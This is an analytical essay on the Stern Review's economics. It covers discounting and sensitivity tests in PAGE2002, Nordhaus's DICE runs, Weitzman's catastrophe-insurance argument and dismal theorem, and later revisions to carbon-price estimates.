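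### Which assumptions matter most

Dietz and colleagues changed one assumption at a time and recorded how far the average loss moved from 10.9 per cent, the figure for the baseline climate with the full list of damages. The effects below are in percentage points. The two marked with an asterisk are rough estimates made without rerunning the model.

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| γ fixed at 3 in every run | +23.3 |
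| δ raised from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent | −7.8 |
| Every uncertain input fixed at its most likely value | −7.6 |
| η raised from 1 to 2 | −7.5 |
| Extra weight for losses in poor regions* | +6 |
| Population growth 40 per cent lower* | −4 |
| Stronger climate feedbacks | +3.6 |
| Catastrophe module removed | −2.9 |
| Poor regions as resilient as the European Union from 2100 | −1.5 |

The damage exponent, γ, has by far the largest effect, but fixing it at 3 treats the worst value in the range as certain. Stern's team had tried less extreme changes in the technical annex to their postscript. In one, higher values of γ raised the loss in the case with stronger feedbacks from 14.4 to 21.9 per cent. This 7.5-point rise is about as large as the effects of δ and η in the other direction, although it starts from a higher base.

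A modeller who kept the Review's ethical assumptions but set every uncertain input to its most likely value would estimate a loss of about 3 per cent, less than a third of the Review's figure. The distributions are lopsided, so the most likely case is much milder than the average one. This supports Stern's view that policy should not be based on the most probable outcome alone.

Dietz and colleagues concluded that the treatment of risk mattered as much to their high estimate as judgements about future generations. The table supports them in that either change alone removes about seven-tenths of the loss. However, as they noted, the effects do not simply add up. The worst runs do most of their damage in the distant future, when temperatures are highest. A low δ gives those years most of the weight, so the Review's ethics and its treatment of risk reinforce each other.

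The catastrophe module matters less than the Review's language suggests. Removing it reduces the estimated loss by about a quarter. Most of the effect of risk comes from runs in which ordinary damage rises steeply with temperature, rather than from melting ice sheets or changes in ocean currents.

Population growth deserves more attention than it gets. The team multiplied each generation's welfare by its size, so assuming a world of 21.5 billion people in 2200 makes losses at that time count for much more. Dietz and colleagues accepted that population growth in the A2 scenario looked excessive. They estimated that reducing it would change the loss figure by 4 points, more than removing the catastrophe module would.

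Faster economic growth has no clear effect on the estimated losses, because it raises the discount rate by making future people richer but also raises emissions. Dietz and colleagues thought that an extra percentage point of growth a year could triple or quadruple the stock of greenhouse gases by early next century. They expected the added damage to outweigh the heavier discounting in the long run.

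They also noted that the Review's figures leave out conflict, migration and the spread of damage from one sector to others. The model also assumes that other consumption can perfectly replace environmental goods. If nature becomes scarcer while manufactured goods become more plentiful, each remaining piece of nature should become more valuable, and they thought that allowing for this would add about 2 percentage points to the losses.

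### Did the model overstate or understate the damage?

Tol and Yohe accused Stern's team of exaggerating the damage in two ways unrelated to ethics: counting risk twice and assuming that vulnerability to climate change would stay constant for two centuries or more. They called both "products of substandard analysis".

The charge of double counting is that the Review allowed for people's dislike of risk twice. In 2000 Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated how much people would pay to avoid a climate catastrophe. Their figure was a certainty equivalent, so it already included an extra amount for dislike of risk. If Hope had put that figure into PAGE2002, Stern's team would have added the extra amount again when it applied expected utility to the results.

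Dietz and colleagues replied that Hope had calibrated PAGE2002 on the wider range of evidence in the IPCC's 2001 report, not on the work of Nordhaus and Boyer. If so, the specific charge fails. They also argued that the model includes too little risk, because many of its ranges come from the spread between other researchers' best guesses, and each researcher was also unsure of their own guess. This is a good reason to think that the true range is wider, but it is a separate argument, since leaving out some risks would not justify counting others twice.

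The dispute over vulnerability is harder to settle. In PAGE2002, people in Africa, India, South-East Asia and Latin America can adapt to the same fraction of market damage in 2200 as they can today, however rich they become. When Dietz and colleagues lowered these regions' vulnerability to the European Union's level all at once in 2100, the loss fell by only 1.5 percentage points. But Tol and Yohe (2009) reproduced the Review's damage estimates with a simple model and found "enormous sensitivity" to the assumption of constant vulnerability.

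One possible explanation is that the team's test allows poor regions to catch up with Europe but does not allow any region to move beyond today's European level. If growth continues at the Review's rate, people in 2200 will on average be about 13 times as rich as in 2000, and they may be able to protect themselves in ways that no country can now afford. The small effect in the test therefore shows that the gap between rich and poor regions matters little for the total, but not that the total would stay high if everyone became much better at coping.

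Dietz and colleagues, however, doubted that rich countries could still avoid nine-tenths of market damage at 5°C of warming. They also noted that in PAGE2002 each extra degree costs less to adapt to than the one before. The opposite seems more likely, because farmers can switch crops and towns can raise their sea walls when warming is slight, but at higher temperatures people may have to abandon farms and evacuate coasts.

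Ackerman and colleagues, including Hope, argued that the Review had understated the damage. They had planned to use the Review's US figures in a study of the cost of climate change to the United States, and were surprised by how small they were. They then revised the model in stages and compared average losses in 2100 as a share of world GDP, which requires no discounting.

- The Review's version gave a loss of 2.2 per cent.
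- Without any adaptation, the loss was 3.4 per cent.
- They then lowered the most likely threshold for a catastrophe from 5 to 3°C, doubled the most likely rate at which its probability rises to 20 points per degree, and raised the most likely γ from 1.3 to 2.25. The loss rose to 6.4 per cent.

Most of the last increase came from catastrophic losses, which rose from 0.3 to 2.6 per cent of GDP. The authors justified the lower threshold by citing research indicating that the ice sheets would be in danger at well below 5°C of warming. They had less support for the new values of γ, which they chose partly because many recent models used an exponent of about 2.

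The authors' summary compares the Review's average loss of 2.2 per cent with a loss of 10.8 per cent, which is the 83rd percentile of their revised runs and which they regarded as the worst of the likely outcomes. The comparable figure is their revised average, 6.4 per cent. Part of the increase in the average comes from removing adaptation altogether. They said that a world without adaptation was unlikely, but they wanted to show how much damage people would have to prevent in one way or another. The rest of the increase, from 3.4 to 6.4 per cent, comes from their revised assumptions about catastrophes and γ, and is the fairest measure of how far they think the Review erred.

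Their best evidence came from outside the model. For the American study, Ackerman and Stanton had estimated the costs of hurricanes, homes lost to rising seas, energy and water supply, one sector at a time. These costs added up to 1.8 per cent of American GDP in 2100. On comparable assumptions, the revised PAGE2002 gave only 0.6 per cent for market damage across the whole American economy.

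## Nordhaus's test: does the conclusion survive market discount rates?

Nordhaus thought it "virtually impossible for mortals outside the group that did the modeling" to trace which assumptions in PAGE2002, the Review's model, had produced its results. He therefore put the Review's discounting into DICE, his own much simpler model, left DICE's climate science and damage estimates unchanged, and looked at how the recommended policy changed.

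### Three runs of DICE

DICE calculates the best levels of saving and emissions cuts for the world in each period. It also calculates a carbon price, equal to the damage that one more tonne of emissions would do on the best path. Nordhaus updated the model with data for 2005 and ran it three times.

In run 1 he used his own parameters, with η at 1 and δ starting at 3 per cent a year and falling slowly to about 1 per cent over 300 years. He had chosen these values so that interest rates, saving and investment in the model matched the real ones. In run 2 he changed only δ, to the Review's 0.1 per cent. In run 3 he kept δ at 0.1 per cent but raised η to 2.25, the value at which the model matched the market data again.

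The discount rates below follow from the Ramsey formula if consumption per head grows by 2 per cent a year. The carbon prices come from the December 2006 working paper.

| Run | δ | η | Discount rate | Price in 2005 per tonne of carbon | The same per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nordhaus's parameters | 3%, falling | 1 | 5.0% | $17.12 | $4.70 |
| 2. The Review's δ | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $159 | $43 |
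| 3. The Review's δ, higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | 4.6% | $19.55 | $5.30 |

Run 1 produces the climate-policy ramp. The carbon price rises to $84 per tonne of carbon in 2050 and $270 in 2100, and the emissions cut grows from 6 per cent in 2005 to 14 per cent in 2050 and 25 per cent in 2100. In run 2, the initial carbon price is nine times as high as in run 1 and the emissions cut reaches 50 per cent by 2015, so the ramp flattens. Run 3's results are very similar to run 1's.

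The Review's figure was $311 per tonne of carbon, about 18 times the price in run 1. Changing δ accounts for a factor of nine. Nordhaus could not explain the remaining factor of two, because DICE and PAGE2002 differ in too many ways. Technical choices can also change the carbon price, though by much less than δ does. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), Cai, Judd and Lontzek found that running DICE in ten-year steps instead of one-year steps raises the best carbon tax by up to about half.

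Nordhaus wrote that even the policy in run 1 would go far beyond the emissions cuts then in place, which fits his verdict that the Review was right "in sign if not in size".

### Why the third run falls back to the first

Money spent on cutting emissions could be invested elsewhere. A dollar invested in factories, education or research grows to about $130 in a century at 5 per cent a year, about $90 at 4.6 per cent, and only $8 at 2.1 per cent. If a dollar spent on emissions cuts today would prevent $50 of damage in a hundred years, the other investments would leave descendants better off at the two higher rates (runs 1 and 3), but the emissions cuts would do so at 2.1 per cent (run 2).

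The return on capital differs because DICE also sets how much the world saves. With δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, giving up a lot of consumption now for later generations is worthwhile. Saving rises, capital becomes plentiful, and its return falls until emissions cuts look attractive by comparison. A higher η makes saving for descendants who will be richer anyway less worthwhile, so capital stays scarce and its return stays high.

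Someone can therefore agree with Stern that a person's date of birth should not matter and still arrive at a carbon price of $20. Run 3 also counts against Nordhaus's statement in the working paper that the Review's conclusions depended decisively on a near-zero δ, because it has a near-zero δ and does not produce them. He was more exact in the abstract of the revised article, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2007, where he attributed the conclusions to a near-zero δ "combined with a specific utility function", by which he meant η = 1.

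Stern's team did not pick η = 1 to get a particular answer. It was the UK Treasury's standard figure for public projects, according to government guidance, but it is at the low end of what economists consider plausible. Heal argued that market returns are irrelevant to the choice of δ in DICE, because the model takes δ as an input and then calculates the returns. That is a good objection to run 1, but it does not affect run 3, which uses the near-zero δ that Heal wanted. Heal also gave 2 to 6 as a reasonable empirical range for risk aversion, which the standard model also measures with η.

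A better objection is that a higher η has two effects, and run 3 captures only one. It discounts losses to rich descendants more heavily, and it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. DICE follows a single future, so run 3 includes only the first effect. PAGE2002 includes both. When Dietz and colleagues raised η from 1 to 2 in that model, the average loss still fell from 10.9 to 3.4 per cent, so the first effect was larger. The second might be larger in a model with fatter tails, meaning higher odds of extreme damage.

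### Saving and the "hair trigger"

Nordhaus had two further complaints about the values in run 2. The first was that they imply people should save far more than anyone does. In run 2 the world's net saving rate nearly doubles, which means cutting consumption by about 14 per cent, or $6 trillion a year. If Americans alone made the whole cut, their consumption would fall by four-fifths.

Dasgupta had made a similar objection with his saving rate of 97.5 per cent, and Stern's team had replied that his example left out technical progress. Nordhaus's figure is much less startling, but that reply does not work against it because DICE includes technical progress.

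Nordhaus also found it hardly "ethically compelling" to ask people today to pay for descendants more than ten times as rich. On the Review's growth assumptions, average consumption would rise from about $7,600 a head to $94,000 in 2200, or $81,000 after the Review's average loss of 13.8 per cent for that year. His objection is fair for the average person, but some people in 2200 may still be poor, and losses are far higher in some of the model's runs.

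A defender of the Review might apply the low δ to climate policy alone and leave the rest of the economy at market rates. Nordhaus called this a roundabout way of slowing climate change. He thought that if the aim is to stay below a dangerous temperature, governments should impose the limit directly, which would be cheaper and more transparent. Some researchers now use DICE this way. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, for example, fixes the temperature target in advance and uses a modified DICE to find the cheapest path to it.

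Nordhaus's second complaint was that the Review's values put present decisions on a "hair trigger" for remote events. He supposed there was a 10 per cent chance of his imaginary wrinkle in the climate, which would reduce output by 0.01 per cent every year from 2200 onwards. Removing that chance would be worth almost 2 per cent of the world's current income, about $1 trillion, with the Review's δ and η, but 0.0002 per cent with conventional discounting.

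The start date makes little difference either. With δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, a permanent percentage loss that begins in 200 years counts as much as about 820 years of that loss at today's value. If it begins in 400 years, the figure is still about 670. The premium also rises and falls with the estimated probability, so if scientists revised their estimate from 10 to 5 per cent, the premium would drop by about $500 billion. Such estimates are speculative, and scientists will almost certainly revise them many times before 2200. Nordhaus also worried that the same reasoning could lead governments with a near-zero δ to start wars today to prevent nuclear proliferation a century from now.

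The complaint has some force against the Review's headline figures, which depend mostly on the years after 2200. It is less persuasive as a reason to wait for better information. Heal pointed out that melted ice sheets and extinct species will not return on any timescale that matters to people. If we expect to learn more, preserving the present climate until we do has value, although Heal admitted that the value is hard to calculate.

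### Weitzman's short version

Weitzman thought large models obscured how much of the dispute came down to discounting, so he reduced it to a single exchange. The world gives up 1 per cent of GDP now and avoids damage of 5 per cent of GDP in a hundred years. The ratio of benefit to cost is

B/C = 5 × e^(100(g − r))

With the Review's values, r exceeds g by only 0.1 of a percentage point and the ratio is 4.5, which Weitzman called "a clear slam-dunk accept". With g at 2 per cent and r at 6 per cent, the ratio is about 0.1, which he called a clear reject. At those rates, the damage avoided would have to be about 55 per cent of GDP for the exchange to be worth making.

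The exchange understates the case for climate policy. The Review's 1 per cent is a yearly cost, so most of it also lies in the future and shrinks with discounting, and some of the damage comes well before the hundredth year. A better comparison uses the simplified losses from the discussion of the balanced growth equivalent, which rise steadily to 2.9 per cent in 2100 and 13.8 per cent in 2200 and then stay at that level. The table shows the constant yearly loss that would do the same harm as these rising losses under different values. Action costs about 1 per cent a year, so it passes the test if the constant loss is larger than that.

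| Values | δ | η | g | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Review's | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 12% |
| Median δ and η in the 2018 survey of experts | 0.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Higher δ only | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Higher η only | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Both higher | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 2% | 0.8% |

These figures leave out risk, and including it would raise them. They also assume that action prevents all the damage, which is too generous. With Weitzman's preferred values, action still fails, but the ratio is about 0.8 rather than 0.1.

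The table also helps in judging the reply from Stern's team. In the technical annex to their postscript, the loss stays above 1 per cent even when δ is 1.5 per cent, which they took as evidence that their conclusion was robust. But they varied δ and η only one at a time. In the simplified example, either change alone leaves a loss about three times the cost of action, while making both reduces the loss almost to that cost. Most of the critics wanted both changes. Weitzman called the team's sensitivity analysis "halfhearted" and thought it pointed to the opposite of robustness.

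Weitzman was less sure of the market rate than his short calculation suggests. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1.4 or 6 per cent. A pound in a hundred years is worth about 25p today at the lower rate and a quarter of a penny at the higher one. The average of those two values is about 12p, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 2 per cent, well below the 3.7 per cent average of the two rates. The longer the period, the closer the combined rate gets to the lowest plausible one, and Weitzman concluded that Stern's rate "may end up being more right than wrong".

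Heal accepted the mathematics but doubted that disagreement among economists should be treated as a set of probabilities over their answers. Much of this disagreement is about ethics, and it isn't obvious what it means for an ethical position to have a 50 per cent chance of being correct. Heal also noted that the method gives a discount rate that falls over time, so a government that recalculated after some years would want to change its plan.

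### Arrow's break-even calculation

Kenneth Arrow, who won the 1972 Nobel prize in economics, shared many of the critics' views on discounting. He thought η should be 2 or 3 and, because of the unrealistic saving rates, that δ should be above zero. But Arrow (2007), in *Global Climate Change*, still concluded that Stern was right.

He started with the Review's average loss of 13.8 per cent in 2200 and raised it to 20 per cent to allow for risk. Losing 20 per cent by 2200 is roughly equivalent to growing at 1.2 instead of 1.3 per cent a year. He compared this with a cost of 1 per cent of output every year for ever. With η at 2, he found that the benefits of action exceed its cost for any δ below 8.5 per cent, a threshold far higher than any δ that had been proposed.

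Arrow's result depends heavily on how he spread the losses over time. If growth slows from today, the loss reaches 1 per cent within about ten years and about 9 per cent by 2100. In the Review's model the average loss is 2.9 per cent in 2100 and, on Nordhaus's reading, less than 1 per cent in 2050. Arrow therefore moved much of the damage to earlier years, which even a high δ hardly discounts. If we use the simplified losses above instead of his and keep the same allowance for risk, the break-even δ is about 3 per cent.

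That is still well above the values most specialists recommend, so a weaker form of Arrow's conclusion holds. Someone who accepts the Review's damage estimates can discount at a considerably higher rate than Stern did and still favour action. Nordhaus, however, kept his own lower damage estimates in all three runs. His experiment showed that the Review's conclusion failed at market rates given those estimates, and later researchers have changed the estimates.

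### What DICE recommends now

The economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson were among the first to do so. According to Heal, they kept Nordhaus's discount rate but divided consumption into manufactured goods and services from nature. They assumed that nature provided about a fifth of consumption and that the supply shrank with the square of warming, which made what was left more valuable. Using their version of DICE, they found that emissions should be cut faster than Stern had recommended. The size of this effect is uncertain, though, since Dietz and colleagues thought that a similar allowance would add only about 2 percentage points to the Review's losses.

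*The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) also keeps the discount rates of DICE-2016 and adds deaths from temperature changes to the damages. This raises the social cost of carbon in 2020 from $37 to $258 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

Martin Hänsel and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, updated DICE's climate science and damage estimates and replaced Nordhaus's discounting with the views of the experts in the 2018 survey. Under about three-quarters of those views, the model's best path kept warming within 2°C, and under about a third it kept warming within 1.5°C. This is strong evidence that DICE can support the targets in the Paris Agreement of 2015, but it is not a test at market rates, because the experts were giving their own recommendations.

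Nordhaus has revised DICE as well, and he still matches its discount rate to the market. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, lowered δ from 1.5 to 1 per cent because market interest rates had fallen, and raised η slightly, from 1.45 to 1.5. The resulting discount rate starts at 4.5 per cent in 2020 and falls to 3.4 per cent by 2100. They also almost doubled the damage estimate, to 3.1 per cent of output at 3°C of warming. A third of that figure comes from tipping points, such as collapsing ice sheets, and another 0.5 percentage points is their own judgement about effects that earlier studies left out.

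In the journal version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) added an allowance for risk that Weitzman had discussed in 2007. An investment that pays off mainly when the economy is doing well must earn a high return, like shares, while one that pays off regardless can earn a low return, like safe government debt. They put emissions cuts halfway between the two. With a safe return of 2 per cent and an extra 5 per cent for full exposure to the economy's risks, the discount rate is 4.5 per cent in the near term and lower later. Weitzman had also tried halfway, using returns of 1 and 7 per cent, but he averaged the present values instead of the rates and got 1.7 per cent over a century. So even economists who agree about the risk of climate investments can get very different discount rates.

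Such revisions have raised the carbon price a great deal. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds artificial intelligence to DICE-2023. In its version without AI, the best carbon tax is $132 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050 and $356 in 2100. Nordhaus's run 1 gave the equivalent of $23 and $74, and inflation explains only a small part of the difference. The best policy now removes 77 per cent of emissions by 2100, compared with 25 per cent in run 1.

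The recommended temperature has moved much less. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, a summary of the DICE-2023 paper by the investment firm Mirova, puts warming on the model's best path at 2.6°C by 2100, well below the 3.6°C of earlier work. But run 1 allowed about 1.8°C of warming between 2000 and 2100, or roughly 2.5°C above the pre-industrial level. Today's DICE therefore has much higher carbon prices than the 2006 version but about the same warming, partly because the world has kept emitting in the meantime.

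## Weitzman's verdict: catastrophe insurance as the better argument

Nordhaus tested the Stern Review by asking how a society that grows steadily richer should spread its consumption over time. Weitzman thought it was probably more important to ask how much people should pay to reduce a small chance of ruin. He found the beginnings of an answer in the parts of the Review that do not depend on its formal model.

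### Catastrophe outside the model

Weitzman picked out one sentence as typical of the Review's urgency. In it, Stern's team warned that emissions over the next few decades could disrupt economic and social life later in this century and in the next, on a scale similar to the world wars and the Great Depression.

The team's *Postscript*, added about a month after publication, gives their most concise explanation of this warning. Under business as usual, greenhouse gases could pass 850 ppm CO2e by the end of the century, more than three times the pre-industrial level. A trebling would bring at least a 50 per cent risk of warming above 5°C in the following decades. Most studies of damage had stopped at 2 or 3°C, so economists knew little about the effects of greater warming. Dietz and colleagues noted that when the world was 5°C colder than now, ice hundreds of metres thick covered much of North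 America and Europe. They expected warming of more than 5°C to push large numbers of people away from the equator, with a risk of severe conflict.

The same reasoning lies behind the upper limit of 550 ppm. The team called that level "still a risky place to be" and saw a strong case for examining lower ones. They gave even odds that 550 ppm would lead to more than 3°C of warming, and in a model from the Hadley Centre, the British government's climate research centre, the chance of more than 5°C was 10 per cent.

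The *Postscript* described the scale of these risks as the main case for action and the modelling in chapter 6 as a complement to it. It also compared the Review's loss figure to the highest insurance premium society should be willing to pay to avoid the risks of climate change, while the actual price was about 1 per cent of GDP.

The Review therefore contains two arguments. One is informal and compares physical dangers directly with the cost of avoiding them. The other adds up the losses in the PAGE2002 model, where a catastrophe reduces output by at most a fifth. Weitzman complained that the team used the model but would not commit to it, or to any other framework in which readers could check the recommendations. His complaint is reasonable for the informal argument, since a government cannot work out from a list of frightening possibilities whether to spend 1 per cent of GDP or 10.

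### From a low discount rate to an insurance premium

Weitzman sensed in the Review a moral fear of leaving future generations a wrecked planet. As he read it, people today could remove much of that danger for one or two per cent of GDP a year, or three at most, and it would be wrong not to pay. Conventional climate-economy models have no place for this fear, and he suggested that it came in "through the back door", in values of δ and η low enough to make the model recommend deep cuts. He thought the high damage estimate and the low cost estimate played a similar but smaller role. In his view, the team should have argued openly that there is a small chance of disaster, of unknown size, and that it is worth paying to reduce it.

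This is guesswork about the team's motives, and Weitzman attributed the harshest version of it to "an uncharitable critic". The team had defended a low δ on ethical grounds that go back to Ramsey, and had said openly that catastrophic risk was their main argument. The charge is much stronger as a criticism of the model, because in the worst runs of PAGE2002 most of the damage comes after 2200, and only a δ close to zero gives those years much weight.

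Discounting works reasonably well for mild warming, because other investments can make up for the losses. Weitzman's examples were air conditioners, sea walls, and spending on education and health, which often earns more than 10 per cent a year in poor countries. He could not think of an investment that would compensate people for mass extinctions and a transformed planet.

The discount rate also depends on how rich people will be, and a catastrophe would make them poorer. Under Weitzman's "trio of twos", a pound delivered in a hundred years is worth only a quarter of a penny today, largely because the person who receives it will be about seven times as rich. If a catastrophe has instead cut consumption to a tenth of today's level, the same pound is worth £13.50 today, with δ and η unchanged. If there is a 3 per cent chance of that catastrophe, a pound delivered whether or not it happens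 is worth about 41p on average. That is more than the 25p it is worth at the Review's discount rate, even though δ is still 2 per cent.

The catastrophe in this example destroys almost 99 per cent of what people would otherwise have had. If it only returned them to today's standard of living, the average value of the pound would be less than a penny. The insurance argument can therefore replace a low discount rate only if the worst outcomes leave people far poorer than they are now.

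Weitzman based his odds of extreme warming on the IPCC's 2007 report. The report's average projection across six emissions scenarios was further warming of 2.8°C within a century, with a standard deviation of about 1.6°C. He inferred a probability of about 15 per cent that warming would exceed 4.5°C and "very roughly" 3 per cent that it would exceed 6°C. A bell curve would give 14 and 2 per cent, so his figures allow for a slightly thicker upper tail.

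These odds are not directly comparable with the Review's much higher figure, a 50 per cent risk of exceeding 5°C. Stern's team counted warming from the pre-industrial level, assumed that emissions kept growing, and looked at the decades after 2100, whereas some of the IPCC's scenarios had much lower emissions. Weitzman also expected the chance of more than 6°C to rise well above 3 per cent after the first century, because temperatures respond slowly to gases already in the air.

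### Why the average can become infinite

Weitzman also had a mathematical reason for thinking that the worst outcomes might dominate the whole calculation. It concerns the value to future people of one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive. If consumption grows by g and δ is left out, that value, relative to the value of a unit today, is

e^(−ηg)

If consumption shrinks, an extra pound in the future is worth more than a pound today, and its value rises faster and faster as the fall gets deeper. Because growth is uncertain, we have to average this value over every possible growth rate g.

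Suppose first that growth follows a bell curve, the normal distribution, and that we know its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. The average is then

e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2)

With η at 2 and μ and σ both at 2 per cent, the second term raises the value of the pound by less than a tenth of a penny, so ordinary risk of this kind hardly matters.

Now suppose we do not know σ and must estimate it from only n past observations. A short record may have missed the most extreme years, so the true σ could be larger than our estimate. To allow for this, we average over all the values of σ that might have produced the data, which mixes narrow bell curves with wide ones. The result nearly matches a single bell curve in the middle but has more probability at the extremes. Statisticians call it a Student-t distribution, here with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

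The answer depends on the extremes. A fall of size x leaves people with a fraction e^(−x) of their consumption, and the value of an extra pound to them grows as e^(ηx). Under the bell curve, the probability of such a fall shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2σ²), which is fast enough to keep the average finite. Under the Student-t distribution, it shrinks only as 1/xⁿ. An exponential eventually outgrows any power of x, so beyond some point each further step into the tail adds more to the average than the step before, and the average is infinite. More data move that point further into the tail, but the average stays infinite however much data there are.

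A society that took this literally would give up almost anything today to send one guaranteed unit of consumption into the future. Weitzman concluded that in principle the effect outweighs the discounting of distant events, and that anyone who leaves it out of a climate model should have to explain why.

The mathematics is sound, but the infinity comes from extremely improbable outcomes. With ten observations of yearly growth and η at 2, the terms in the average begin to rise only when consumption has fallen by more than 99 per cent within one year. On Weitzman's figures for growth, the probability of such a fall is about one in a billion billion. We can learn nothing about so rare an event from records of past growth, so the shape of the probability curve that far out depends entirely on the statistician's choice of formula.

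Weitzman developed what became known as the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He regarded the abstract theorem as rigorous, his numbers for the climate as less rigorous, and his thoughts on policy as speculative. Even the theorem depends on choices that a modeller could make differently.

- Nothing known in advance puts a firm limit on how variable growth can be.
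- An extra unit becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero.
- Climate damage can in fact push consumption that low.
- Society should maximise expected utility even when it can hardly estimate the probabilities.

Weitzman accepted that the first of these has to be judged case by case, because in some fields prior knowledge does limit the tail. He thought there was very little such knowledge about climate change.

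### How fat is the climate's tail?

A distribution has a fat tail, in Weitzman's definition, if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. His best evidence that climate change has one comes from the physics of feedbacks. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warming also causes other changes, such as the loss of reflective ice, that add to it. If feedbacks return a fraction f of any warming as further warming, the total is

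1.2 / (1 − f)

When f is 0.6, the total is 3°C, the usual best estimate. As f approaches 1, the total grows without limit, so modest uncertainty about f produces very lopsided uncertainty about temperature.

Weitzman collected 22 studies of this total, known as climate sensitivity, and gave them equal weight. He took them to imply a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C. He then added Margaret Torn and John Harte's estimate that greenhouse gases released by the warming itself, from thawing soils for example, would raise f by 0.067. This raises the central figure only from 3 to 3.6°C, but the 5 per cent figure from 7 to 11.5°C and the 1 per cent figure from 10 to 22.6°C.

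On this basis he put the rough odds that the world would warm by more than 10°C within about two centuries at 5 per cent if governments cut emissions only gradually, and the odds of more than 20°C at 1 per cent. He described the method as simplistic, and later science has made these figures look too high. In 2021 the IPCC gave a range of 2 to 5°C for climate sensitivity with at least 90 per cent confidence. If we take 5°C instead of 7°C as the 5 per cent figure and add the same amount to f, the result is about 7°C rather than 11.5°C. That would still be a catastrophe, and the physics still makes the distribution lopsided, but the extreme warming that made his numbers so alarming is now much less likely.

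### Limits on losses and on the premium

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) thought Weitzman's argument made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but found that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not cover a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) wrote that those conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and society's aversion to risk.

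Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, pressed the point about risk aversion in a 2011 symposium to which Nordhaus and Weitzman also contributed. He thought it made little sense to assume that an extra unit of consumption could be infinitely valuable. If a modeller caps that value, its average is finite however fat the tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify a higher payment than a fat-tailed one, if it puts more probability on outcomes that are very bad but not extreme.

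The next table shows what difference a limit makes. It gives the share of today's consumption that would be worth paying to remove a 3 per cent chance that people a century from now lose some share of theirs. For simplicity, it compares one year's payment now with one year's loss then. Under the trio of twos, people a century from now would, without that loss, be about seven times as rich as people today.

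| Loss in the catastrophe | Consumption left under the trio of twos, relative to today | Worth paying with the Review's δ and η | Worth paying with the trio of twos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 370% | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 74% | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 7% | 12% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.7% | 17% | 35% |

Weitzman is right that the tail can outweigh discounting. For a loss of 99.9 per cent, his conventional values justify a payment twice as large as the Review's do, because a higher η gives more weight to extreme poverty. But his values justify the larger payment only in the bottom row. If the worst case is a loss of 90 per cent, the Review's values still support a payment about twelve times as large as his do. So the discount rate stops mattering only when the catastrophe is close to the end of civilisation, and a 3 per cent chance of more than 6°C of warming is not a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophe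 that severe.

Weitzman knew he needed some limit to get a finite answer. He proposed a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing one expected death. His version would measure how much consumption society would give up to lower the risk that civilisation or the natural world ends. He said the results would depend critically on this number and that it was presumably very large. But nobody can observe it in a market, so the method replaces an argument about δ with one about how bad the end of civilisation would be.

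The infinite value also implies less about spending than it seems to, because it applies only to the first guaranteed unit of consumption sent to the future. Once that unit is secure, future consumption cannot fall below it, and the next unit has only a finite value. Cutting emissions does not provide even one guaranteed unit, because it lowers the probability of disaster without eliminating it. It therefore differs from insurance, which pays out after a fire, and is more like fitting better wiring to make a fire less likely. Yohe (2010), reviewing a later book by Stern that relied more heavily on risk, objected on these grounds to any suggestion that good policy can simply avoid some of the catastrophes. He cited the financial crisis and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill as reminders that hedging offers no guarantees.

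Other catastrophes compete for the same money. A pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid could also ruin civilisation, and Pindyck argued that a society cannot treat climate change as the only such threat. In the bottom row of the table, removing one risk is worth 35 per cent of consumption. A government that paid this much to remove each of three such risks would spend more than everything the society consumes. Governments therefore have to compare threats by how much danger each pound removes. A fat tail is a reason to spend more on reducing catastrophes in general, but it does not show that the money should go to the climate first. Emissions cuts can still compare well, because they also prevent the ordinary damage that makes up most of the Review's estimate.

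Weitzman responded to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). By the time of the symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. That seems the right way to defend it. A government cannot use the theorem to work out what premium to pay, but the theorem shows why a modeller who ignores the extremes may get the premium badly wrong.

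### A gradual ramp with an emergency plan

Although the argument could justify unlimited spending, Weitzman's advice in 2007 was surprisingly moderate. He wanted governments to begin with the climate-policy ramp and deepen emissions cuts steadily over the next decade or two. Meanwhile, he wanted them to fund serious research into whether anyone could detect a runaway catastrophe early. He asked what the best possible system of sensors would cost and how much time a warning would leave to act.

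Weitzman also wanted a plan for responding to a climate emergency. One option was geoengineering, such as spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to imitate the cooling that follows a large volcanic eruption. The measure would be reversible because sulphate particles eventually fall out of the air, and governments could cut emissions drastically in the meantime. Weitzman knew that many people disliked the idea, but he expected the public to demand it if disaster seemed close. He also wanted to know how the tail risks of geoengineering, nuclear power and buried carbon dioxide compared with those of warming.

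After ten or twenty years, governments could review what they had learned and, if necessary, "declare all-out war" on emissions. If research showed that warnings would come too late or that the damage would be irreversible, Weitzman thought they should stop delaying and cut emissions drastically.

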